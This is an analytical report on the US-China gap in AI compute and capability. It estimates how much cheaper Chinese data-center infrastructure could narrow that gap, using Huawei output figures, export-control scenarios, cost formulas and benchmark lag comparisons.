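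McGuire adds that no plausible increase in volume would let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, double the high end of public estimates. Huawei's output would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's compute to 2%, because Nvidia's chips would improve faster than Huawei's production grew. Even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's compute. McGuire made these forecasts in late 2025. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million chips for 2026, which is between his middle and high cases.

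The captive-market argument is stronger for the companies that supply Huawei. Without the controls, Huawei would probably buy its HBM from Samsung, as it did until the end of 2024, and CXMT would have to win customers from firms that are years ahead. The controls have given CXMT a guaranteed buyer. Evidence from wartime aircraft factories suggests that this demand matters, since plants short of capacity raised their productivity most when orders came in. Chinese makers of lithography machines benefit for the same reason.

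Selling Nvidia chips to China would not necessarily take the market away from Chinese chipmakers, because Beijing itself limits imports. Patel and colleagues think China would try to build its own chip industry under any American policy. Sales would also give Chinese AI companies a lot of compute immediately. McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s (3 million H100-equivalents) would exceed what China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. That is more than three times Huawei's expected output for 2026. By selling the chips, the United States would give up a large lead now to slow a rival that might become a serious competitor after 2030.

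*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) takes seriously the advantage China gets from its protected market but still rates the United States and its allies as dominant in semiconductors. It rates China as ahead in energy.

### How wide the compute gap could become

Nvidia's yearly production is about 25 times Huawei's in 2026, but the compute gap between the United States and China is much smaller. This is because Nvidia sells chips all over the world, and Chinese firms also use smuggled, licensed and rented chips, along with those they bought before the controls. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that if no American chips reached China in 2026, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip made for China, the ratio would fall below four.

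Domestic output is nevertheless becoming a large part of China's AI compute. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of Chinese AI compute, which implies national production of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, so domestic production may increase its stock by more than half in one year.

Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies. The strict scenario, mentioned earlier, assumes firm enforcement and no H200 licenses. Each has two versions for 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

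| Scenario | Compute gap in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip growth | 2030, strong Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Under strict controls, success in domestic chipmaking would narrow the gap in compute between the United States and Chinese firms from 17 times to 5 times. Chinese compute would rise from 6% to 20% of the American total. In the transactional scenario, it would rise from 20% to 33%. The gain is about the same in both cases, but the ratio changes more under strict controls because Chinese firms have little other compute.

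American policy matters about as much as chip growth in 2030. Moving from the strict path to the transactional one raises China's total from 6% to 20% of the American total if chip growth is weak, and from 20% to 33% if it is strong. These figures are approximate, since the published gaps are round numbers and the American total may differ between scenarios. In 2027 policy matters more than chip growth, because Chinese factories can't expand much by then. A gap of 7 times gives Chinese firms 14% of the American total, and a gap of 12 times gives them 8%.

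Rhodium Group's strong-growth case looks unlikely before the end of the decade, given Epoch AI's projections. Huawei would have enough Chinese HBM for only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and most of the growth would have to come in 2029 and 2030 from memory lines that CXMT and others have yet to build. However, forecasters have recently raised their estimates for CXMT's total output and for Chinese-made lithography machines. Rhodium Group expects US policy to end up between its two scenarios while Beijing continues to push for self-reliance.

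## How much compute cheaper infrastructure buys

Chinese factories won't close the compute gap before 2030, so it matters how much cheap buildings, power equipment and electricity can help Chinese firms get more compute from the chips they obtain. The estimate below is this report's own rough arithmetic from published prices. It is precise enough to distinguish a 10% gain from a doubling, but not to make much finer distinctions.

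### The basic formula

Take an American AI data center and set its total yearly cost at 1. Let n be the share of that cost that goes to non-chip inputs (in the earlier formula for the number of chips, n was a dollar amount). If a Chinese firm gets the same servers at the same price but pays a fraction d less for everything else, the same compute costs it 1 − n·d. Relative to the American site, its compute per dollar is

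1 / (1 − n·d)

Servers make up about 60% of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model, so n, the share spent on everything else, is about 0.4. A 40% discount on that share would buy 1 / (1 − 0.16) = 1.19 times as much compute for the same money. Even free infrastructure would buy only 1.67 times as much, because the buyer still has to pay for the servers.

| Non-chip share of yearly cost | 20% discount | 40% discount | 60% discount | Free infrastructure |
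|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.43 |
| 40% | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The non-chip share depends mostly on how long the servers last. It is about 31% if they last three years and 46% if they last seven.

A 40% discount on every non-chip input is a generous assumption. Chinese buyers have no clear price advantage in networking, which is 8% of the cost. Shanghai construction prices would save 8% to 11% of the yearly total, western Chinese electricity would save about 3%, and running costs at half the American level would save another 2%. Together these savings come to 13% to 16%, enough to buy 15% to 19% more compute for the same money.

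### The price of using more power

The formula assumes that both countries use the same chips, but Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Huawei's CloudMatrix uses about 2.3 times as much power per unit of compute as Nvidia's rack. Infrastructure that is 40% cheaper per megawatt therefore costs 0.6 × 2.3 = 1.38 times as much per unit of compute.

Only some costs grow with power, though. The building, its power and cooling equipment and the electricity do, and they make up 28% of the yearly cost. Networking, staff and the other running costs, the remaining 12%, depend more on the number of chips or the size of the operation. The cost of a unit of compute in China, relative to the American site, is then roughly

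0.60·c + 0.12 + 0.28·k·(1 − d)

Here c is the price of servers per unit of compute relative to the American price, and k is the relative power use. If servers cost the same (c = 1), k is 2.3 and the infrastructure discount d is 40%, the total is 1.11, so a Chinese firm gets 10% less compute per dollar than an American one. The discount has to exceed 1 − 1/k, or 57%, before cheaper infrastructure outweighs the extra power use. Shanghai's construction prices come close to that discount only when compared with Silicon Valley's.

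Two real sites give a similar result. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 1.112 million H100-equivalents at 946 megawatts, or about 1,175 per megawatt, which is 2.5 times the figure for Huawei's Horinger campus. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database, construction costs $12 billion per gigawatt of power for servers and network equipment, so Colossus 2's buildings would have cost about $11 billion. A campus like Horinger with the same compute would need 2.3 gigawatts, and its buildings would cost about $17 billion at a 40% discount.

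### What further learning would add

If every non-chip input had a 20% learning rate, three doublings of cumulative output would cut non-chip costs by 49% and total costs by about 20%. Few of these inputs have a learning rate that high. If the 20% rate applied only to networking, backup power and cooling equipment, three doublings would cut total costs by 6%. Three doublings would take about eight years, even if cumulative output grew by 30% a year.

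American buyers would share much of the gain. If non-chip costs fell by 49% in both countries and Chinese non-chip prices stayed 40% below American ones, the American site's cost would fall from 1 to 0.80 and the Chinese site's from 0.84 to 0.72, measured relative to the American site's initial cost. The Chinese advantage in compute per dollar would shrink from 19% to 11%. Learning that spreads abroad makes the Chinese discount less valuable because the discount then applies to a smaller share of total cost.

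If none of the savings from learning reached American buyers, the Chinese advantage would grow to 38%. That would take trade barriers on nearly everything in the building, which either side could impose. The International Energy Agency warns in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that power electronics and similar equipment depend on critical inputs from a few producers, notably China. Beijing could withhold those inputs, as it has begun to do with battery technology.

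### Chips on sale at a fixed price

Cheap infrastructure helps most when a firm can buy as many chips as it can afford at a fixed price. Licensed H200 sales came closest to this, but the license terms offset much of the advantage. Reuters reports that the arrangement imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way to China. If the buyer paid the whole tariff and the price of the entire server rose by 25%, the yearly cost would rise by 15% of the American total. A 40% discount on everything else would save 16% of that total, nearly canceling the increase.

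These sales have also stopped. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The stored chips equal about 30% of all the compute China had at the end of 2025, so releasing them would add more compute than a 19% gain across that stock.

Huawei also sells AI chips, and they haven't always cost more per unit of compute than Nvidia's. Epoch AI found that the 2022 Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's computing power at a third of its price. The newer Ascend 950DT costs 2.5 times as much per unit of compute as Nvidia's B300 if it sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes. Given that price and the power use of Huawei's latest system, compute in China would cost about 2.4 times as much as in the United States, and still 1.6 times as much even if infrastructure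 in China were free.

The result is better for China in the decode stage of inference, where speed depends on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI calculates that both chips provide about 0.2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per dollar. Cunningham estimates that they also use about the same energy per token, so a Chinese firm would keep the full 15% to 19% advantage from its infrastructure. But the equal bandwidth per dollar depends on the $20,000 price. At the $37,000 that Huawei was quoting in September, the same service would cost about a third more than in the United States, even with infrastructure 40% cheaper.

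### ChinaTalk's 400-megawatt comparison

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares three years of costs for a data center full of servers in each country, modeled on Microsoft's 400-megawatt Fairwater 1 in Wisconsin. After cooling, ordinary processors and storage, 312 megawatts remain for AI servers. In the United States, construction costs $10 million per megawatt and electricity costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $6 million and 6 cents in China. The American site holds 2,154 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, while a Chinese site could hold either about 29,500 servers with eight H200s each or 520 CloudMatrix systems.

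ChinaTalk estimates each system's training speed by multiplying its memory bandwidth by an assumed 200 operations per byte read from memory. It doesn't use peak speeds because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The last two rows of the table are calculated from ChinaTalk's inputs, using H100-equivalents to measure peak compute.

| | GB200 in the United States | H200 in China | CloudMatrix in China |
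|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| AI servers | $5.6 billion | $13.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Electricity, three years | $0.57 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Staff, three years | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $16.6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Usable compute (petaflops) | 248,000 | 227,000 | 128,000 |
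| Usable petaflops per $1 million | 24 | 14 | 18 |
| H100-equivalents per $1 million | 37 | 14 | 22 |

A petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second.

By ChinaTalk's figures, a Chinese site with H200s has 91% as much usable compute as the American one but costs 60% more, so it gets 14 petaflops per $1 million against 24. These figures contradict ChinaTalk's conclusion that savings on construction and other costs give the Chinese site a similar amount of compute per dollar. The two sites are close only in compute per megawatt, which matters little in a country with power to spare. CloudMatrix provides more compute per dollar than the H200, about three-quarters of the American figure, but Huawei can't make many of these systems.

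Cheap infrastructure helps in this comparison. If the Chinese sites paid American prices for construction, power and staff, the H200 site would get 12 petaflops per $1 million instead of 14, and the CloudMatrix site 14 instead of 18. The gain is larger for CloudMatrix because its servers cost less per megawatt, so the building is a larger share of the total cost. ChinaTalk overstates the gains somewhat by charging the building's full cost to three years of use. Spreading the costs with Epoch AI's recovery factors reduces the gains to 9% for the H200 and 23% for CloudMatrix.

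Server prices matter far more than any of this, as ChinaTalk stresses. One reader objected that ChinaTalk's figures put its American site at $26 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia's chief executive talks of $40 to $60 billion. ChinaTalk's assumed price of $2.6 million for a GB200 rack does look low. SemiAnalysis puts it at $3.1 million for a typical hyperscaler, or about $3.9 million with networking and storage, and Bernstein's June 2026 estimate was $4.3 million. The price of an H200 server is also uncertain. ChinaTalk uses $450,000 but considers $322,500 to $500,000 possible, and SemiAnalysis puts a server with the older H100 at about $250,000, including networking and storage.

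| Price per GB200 rack | American site, petaflops per $1 million | Price per H200 server | Chinese site, petaflops per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.6 million | 24 | $500,000 | 13 |
| $3.1 million | 22 | $450,000 | 14 |
| $3.9 million | 19 | $322,500 | 18 |
| $4.3 million | 18 | $250,000 | 22 |

Raising only the GB200 price narrows the American lead but does not remove it. The two sites reach parity on ChinaTalk's measure only if GB200s are expensive and H200s are cheap. At $3.9 million per GB200 rack and $250,000 per H200 server, the Chinese site would come out ahead on that measure, with 22 petaflops per $1 million against 19, but it would still have about a fifth less peak compute per dollar. A Chinese buyer would also be unlikely to get an H200 server at that price, given the tariff and the scarcity of the chips.

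ChinaTalk's price of $8 million for a CloudMatrix also allows a rough estimate of Horinger's cost. Epoch AI lists the cost as $6.4 billion, but its method applies the same American cost per watt to every site. About 105,000 Ascend 910Cs would cost $2.2 billion if bought as CloudMatrix systems. Construction at 40% below Epoch AI's figure adds $1.2 billion, for a total of $3.4 billion. That is about $42,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $32,000 for Colossus 2 based on Epoch AI's figures. At American construction prices Horinger would have cost $4.2 billion, so cheaper construction would have saved about a fifth.

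### A fixed number of chips

If a firm can't get more chips at any price, spending less on the building won't get it more compute. Chinese companies have acted as if they were in this position. ChinaTalk reports that Tencent cut its capital spending by 25% in a year because it couldn't get chips, while analysts expected American hyperscalers to raise theirs by more than 35% in 2026.

A firm with cheap infrastructure can still get more work out of the chips it already has by keeping them running longer. Electricity is only a small part of the cost. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses a rental price of $2.40 an hour for an H100 and an average draw of 7.3 kilowatts for a server with eight of them. Including cooling, electricity for each chip costs about 9 cents an hour at the average American price and 5 cents in Ningxia. An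 H100 could lose 95% of its rental value and still earn more than its electricity costs at either price. The difference in electricity prices affects whether a chip is worth running only when an hour of its time is worth between 5 and 9 cents.

Whether an operator has spare power capacity matters more than the price of that capacity. A megawatt can power about 940 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks to provide about 2,750 H100-equivalents. An American operator with no spare power can nearly triple its compute by scrapping its H100s to make room for the new racks, while a Chinese operator with spare power can put the new racks in another building and keep its H100s as well.

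The faster a firm's chip purchases grow, the less it gains from keeping old chips, because they make up a smaller share of its compute. The table shows how much more compute a firm has if it retires chips after seven years instead of five.

| Yearly growth in compute purchased | Extra compute from two more years of use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 100% | 2% |

Huawei's output, measured in H100-equivalents, is growing by about 45% in 2026 if most of its 2025 chips were 910Cs. At that rate, using cheaper infrastructure to keep old chips running adds about 10% to compute. The gain would be larger if export controls held China's chip supply flat, so old chips add more compute, in relative terms, when the controls are more effective.

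More backup power can also keep chips running more of the time. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that raising a site's uptime from 90% to 99% is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in extra compute, and that each further step, such as from 99% to 99.9%, is worth about a tenth as much as the one before. Cheap batteries could make 99.9% uptime affordable in China even though it isn't in the United States, but a site that already runs 99% of the time would gain less than 1% in compute.

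### Chips at a rising price

Most of the chips that Chinese firms can still get at home are neither fixed in price nor fixed in number. Smugglers and Huawei can supply somewhat more, but only at higher prices. Suppose the price of servers rises in proportion to Nᵉ, where N is the quantity that all Chinese firms together buy, relative to what they would buy without the discount. If infrastructure is 40% cheaper and total spending stays the same, N solves

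0.60·N^(1+e) + 0.24·N = 1

The exponent e measures how steeply sellers raise their prices.

| Price rise needed to get 10% more chips | Exponent e | Extra compute from 40% cheaper infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 14% |
| 10% | 1 | 11% |
| 21% | 2 | 7% |
| 61% | 5 | 4% |

As chip supply tightens, savings on infrastructure go toward higher chip prices instead of more chips. A single firm with cheaper infrastructure can outbid its rivals, but that leaves fewer chips for other Chinese firms. When every firm has the same savings, they bid against one another, and most of the savings go to smugglers and chipmakers.

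The steep end of the table looks more realistic, because Huawei has raised its prices sharply while memory limits how many chips it can make. Huawei can spend the extra money on research, but that won't produce many more chips until its suppliers make more memory.

Higher server prices also shrink the share of total cost that cheaper infrastructure can reduce. Tom's Hardware reports quotes of $5 million to $7 million for a Vera Rubin rack, and Morgan Stanley expects $7.8 million. The new rack draws 220 kilowatts, compared with 137 for the GB200, so its cost per megawatt ranges from about the same to 57% higher. At the upper end, the non-chip share falls to about 30%, and a 40% discount on that share buys 14% more compute instead of 19%.

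### An America short of power

Chinese infrastructure could also get chips running sooner, while American ones wait for power. Wood Mackenzie puts the wait for a domestically made electrical transformer at 48 weeks in China, compared with an average of 143 weeks in the United States.

Newkirk and colleagues count each hour that a chip waits for power as $2.40 of lost rent. At that rate, a year's wait costs about $21,000 per H100, or $2.1 billion for a site with 100,000 of them. A year of electricity for the same site would cost about $76 million at the average American price.

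They then compare ways to power such a site. A grid connection takes two and a half to five years, a private gas plant takes about four years, and solar panels with batteries take two. Off-grid solar power is expensive, at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in West Texas for a site that has to run 99% of the time. But when the rent lost while waiting for power is included, solar with direct-current wiring is the cheapest option in 85% of American locations. If gas plants took three years instead of four, that share would fall to about 55%.

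The method probably overstates the cost of waiting because it assumes that the chips are available to rent out elsewhere from the first day of construction. Developers usually order servers late so the chips don't sit idle. The method also estimates waits for a grid connection from records of power plants, and data centers may wait for a different length of time.

The 27-cent price still limits what the shortage can cost a developer with good sunshine and two years to build. Paying 27 cents instead of 8.3 would raise the total yearly cost of Epoch AI's site by about 16%. A Chinese site with the same chips and 40% cheaper infrastructure would then get 38% more compute per dollar, double its advantage over an American site on the grid.

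The larger risk is lost time. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center, measured by compute, has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. A national total probably grows more slowly than the record, so the table also shows the effect if American compute doubles each year. The table starts from a compute gap of 12 at the end of the year and delays part of that year's new American capacity by twelve months.

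| Share of new US capacity that opens a year late | Compute gap if US compute doubles yearly | Compute gap if it grows 3.3 times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| 10% | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| 25% | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 9 | 7.8 |
| All | 6 | 3.7 |

A total freeze isn't happening. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the three largest sites it tracks, all American, at about 1,037, 946 and 824 megawatts in November. The smallest, OpenAI's site in Abilene, had about 300 megawatts running in April. These sites would not be growing so fast if most American projects were a year behind. The effect of delays is also temporary, because the American total recovers when a delayed site opens in 2028, while a Chinese site with cheaper infrastructure keeps its savings.

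### Against the compute gap

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027, which also count rented chips, give ratios of 7 and 12. The table applies each result to both ratios. For comparison, the last row adds the three million H200s that the Council on Foreign Relations warned against selling. Those chips would roughly double the compute China will have at the end of 2026.

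| Situation | Effect on compute | Gap of 7 becomes | Gap of 12 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at a fixed price | China +15% to +19% | 5.9 to 6.1 | 10.1 to 10.4 |
| Fixed price plus a 25% tariff on servers | China +1% | 6.9 | 11.9 |
| Chips at a rising price | China +4% to +11% | 6.3 to 6.7 | 10.8 to 11.5 |
| Fixed number of chips, old ones kept two years longer | China +10% | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| A quarter of new US capacity a year late | US −13% to −17% | 5.8 to 6.1 | 9.9 to 10.5 |
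| Three million H200s sold to China | China about +100% | 3.5 | 6 |

The table's figures for China's gains from cheaper infrastructure are upper limits, because they apply the gains to all Chinese compute. Chips rented abroad get no benefit, and chips already installed get little. The case with rising chip prices is closest to the market in late 2026, and it suggests a gain in the single digits.

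Even if infrastructure were free and chips were on open sale, gaps of 4.2 and 7.2 would remain. Beijing could gain more compute by letting in the H200s stored in Hong Kong than Chinese firms could by making every data center 40% cheaper to build and power.

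## From compute to AI capability

Cheap infrastructure would give Chinese firms at most about 1.2 times as much compute, while the compute gap is 7 to 12 times. But seven times the compute doesn't make a model seven times as capable, and the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months.

### Why capability follows the logarithm of compute

Training teaches a language model to predict text, and its errors shrink as developers spend more compute. Researchers call this relation a scaling law. Leaving aside the errors that no model could avoid, it has the same form as the learning curve:

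error = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the compute used in training, and a and b are constants. Each doubling of C cuts the error by the same percentage, so going from 10,000 chips to 20,000 helps about as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. Capability therefore rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, or the number of times compute has doubled.

Test results fit this pattern. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. The compute of the largest AI data center doubled every seven months over much the same period, so the best score rose about eight points per doubling. This is loose evidence for the scaling law, because algorithms also improved, and data and research spending grew.

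### Turning compute into months

Suppose the compute at the frontier doubles every T months. A country with F times less compute then has what the leader had this many months ago:

lag = T × log₂(F)

With a doubling time of seven months, a 1.2-fold gain is about a quarter of a doubling, equivalent to a little under two months of growth. A sevenfold gap is 2.8 doublings, or about 20 months. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed growth rate.

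| Growth rate used | Doubling time | 1.2-fold gain | Sevenfold gap | Twelvefold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI site since 2024 | 7 months | 1.8 months | 20 months | 25 months |
| Largest AI site, as planned to January 2028 | 10 months | 2.7 months | 29 months | 37 months |
| Training compute, GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 6 months | 1.6 months | 17 months | 22 months |
| Training compute, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 17 months | 4.6 months | 49 months | 62 months |
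| Largest site since 2024, plus better algorithms | 4 months | 1.0 month | 11 months | 14 months |

The second row uses Epoch AI's list of planned sites, in which the largest site's compute rises from 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion. When growth is slower, each factor of compute corresponds to more months, because the leader takes longer to grow by that factor. Developers may still announce larger sites for 2027, which would shorten the doubling time.

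Each of the two training rows is based on a single model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. For two models from the summer of 2025, it estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, but labels both figures speculative. GPT-5 scored higher despite using about an eighth of the compute. Most American developers no longer disclose these numbers, so estimates of the growth of training compute in 2026 are largely guesswork.

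The last row accounts for better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, released two years after GPT-4, scored 11 points higher with about a sixth of the training compute. This roughly implies that the compute needed for a given score halved every nine months or faster, although DeepSeek may also have learned from the output of stronger models. If both countries have the same algorithms, the leader's progress combines the two trends, and its effective compute doubles about every four months.

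The months in the table vary more than fourfold, but the ratio between the columns doesn't change. At any growth rate, a 1.2-fold gain closes about 9% of a sevenfold gap and 7% of a twelvefold one. In late 2026, rising chip prices leave a gain of 4% to 11% from cheaper infrastructure, which closes 2% to 5% of the sevenfold gap.

### The measured lag

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. No Chinese model led the index in that time.

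The table is an update based on the 2026 index scores. It gives the time between the release of each Chinese model and the release of the first American model to reach its score.

| Chinese model | Release | Index score | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months |
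| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | August 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 4.9 months |

Companies release models in jumps, which makes such figures less precise. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that matching a model to the American one scoring just above it gives a different lag from matching it to the one just below. For Kimi K3, the two methods give 4.4 and 5.3 months. The uncertainty in the scores matters more, since Kimi K3's 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7 corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months. American companies have also released stronger models since August.

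US government testers get similar results. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates the model as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

Kimi K3 prompted much larger claims about China's progress. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that it beat the leading American models in one ranking of front-end coding. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, as concluding that China had caught up. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the gap was six months and thought the model did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

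Other reports express the gap as a percentage of benchmark scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, gives about 3% in October. The percentage gap shrinks when tests become too easy. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, while the American models scored between 91% and 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private so developers can't train on it, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 78% and 80%.

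The lag also varies by skill. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In tests on 41 known browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

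### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap implies

A sevenfold gap in compute should put China 11 to 29 months behind at the growth rates of the largest sites, but the measured lag is four to nine months. Part of the difference comes from how compute is measured. The sevenfold figure counts chips by location, so China's total excludes the American chips that its companies rent abroad. A national total is also a poor guide to the compute used in one training run, since a company can put a large share of its chips into a single model.

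In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The paper examines whether better use of compute can make up for a tenfold shortage. Its main point is that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than its rival. If both companies adopt the same improvement, the gap remains tenfold.

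Poorer companies don't clearly have an advantage in inventing better algorithms. Scarcity gives them a reason to try risky ideas that could save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three to four times its size. But testing ideas also takes compute, and most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments. Richer companies also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

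Copying published or leaked ideas helps more, because the follower skips the failed attempts. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals produced their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, perhaps a tenth as many as o1. Even a follower that learns the method on the day of release needs time to repeat the training, though, and the leader can copy in return, especially from Chinese companies that publish their models.

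Of the three, distillation favors followers most. A developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them, so the leader's spending directly benefits the follower. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that this reduces the compute needed several-fold, but the savings vary by skill. A distilled model about a fifth the size of DeepSeek-R1 scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97%, but 49% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 72%. Distillation also can't replace the trial-and-error training that teaches a model to carry out long tasks.

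These figures are roughly consistent. If distillation and copying save Chinese companies a factor of three, a sevenfold gap shrinks to 2.3-fold. The remaining gap equals about nine months of growth at the largest site's rate, or five months once better algorithms are included, which is close to the lags in the table. The factor of three is only one reading of "several-fold", so the agreement shows only that the numbers are compatible. Even so, a threefold saving closes six times as many months of the gap as a 1.2-fold gain from infrastructure.

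Chinese companies are working hard to train their AI models on the output of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated methods for doing this, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

The advantage depends on access that American companies can restrict. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because safeguards against distillation have improved. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Both accounts come from unnamed sources. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall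 behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months. An extra six months between releases would set Moonshot back several times as far as cheaper infrastructure could move it forward.

### One strong model, many users, many agents

A model's capability grows with the logarithm of the compute used to train it, but the number of users a company can serve grows about in proportion to its chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the US think tank, compares this to manufacturing, where a company with few production lines can still build one excellent product but can't make many of them. If American companies could run 7 million AI agents at once and Chinese companies 1 million, cheaper infrastructure would raise the Chinese number to at most 1.2 million, and to between 1.04 and 1.11 million at late-2026 chip prices.

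Cheap power is more useful for inference than for training, because it makes old chips economical to keep using and because agents that work for hours without a user waiting can run wherever electricity is cheapest. But electricity is still a small share of the cost.

Model design affects serving costs much more than a 20% increase in compute does. Halving the compute needed per answer doubles the number of users a company can serve, which is five times the gain. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to the compute used.

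Revenue from serving models also pays for the next round of training. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. A company short of chips serves fewer customers and so has less money to buy chips, which can prolong a shortage that would otherwise be temporary.

AI research agents use compute both to run and to carry out experiments. A company that runs more copies of a better model can design and test more improvements. According to Epoch AI's April essay, the gains from these agents were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, though they would probably become so within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. Infrastructure savings of a few percent would let a lagging company run a few percent more research agents, all on a model that is already months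 behind.

### What rests on infrastructure

On the estimates used here, growth in compute accounts for a little over half of recent progress and better algorithms for the rest. Non-chip inputs (buildings, power, cooling, networking and electricity) make up about 40% of the yearly cost of compute, so by cost they account for roughly a fifth of the progress. China's only advantage here is paying less for these inputs, which is worth at most one to two points on a capability index that rises 14 points a year. The gain happens once, so lower prices would keep a Chinese company a month or two closer to the frontier but would not bring it closer each year.

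AI capability also depends heavily on algorithms, data and researchers, but manufacturing scale doesn't make any of them cheaper. A factory that doubles its output of electrical transformers gets better at making transformers. An algorithm costs almost nothing to copy once somebody has found it, and researchers get better at finding algorithms by running experiments, which takes chips. China is strong in AI research, but that strength doesn't depend on its battery plants.

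### Does compute stay decisive?

RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 but argued that this would matter little, because the United States had 77% of the world's AI compute and China 12%. More compute would let American companies use AI in more places across the economy, support more competing developers and try more ideas. The forecast of parity was too early, at least on Epoch AI's index, but the argument about deployment doesn't depend on it.

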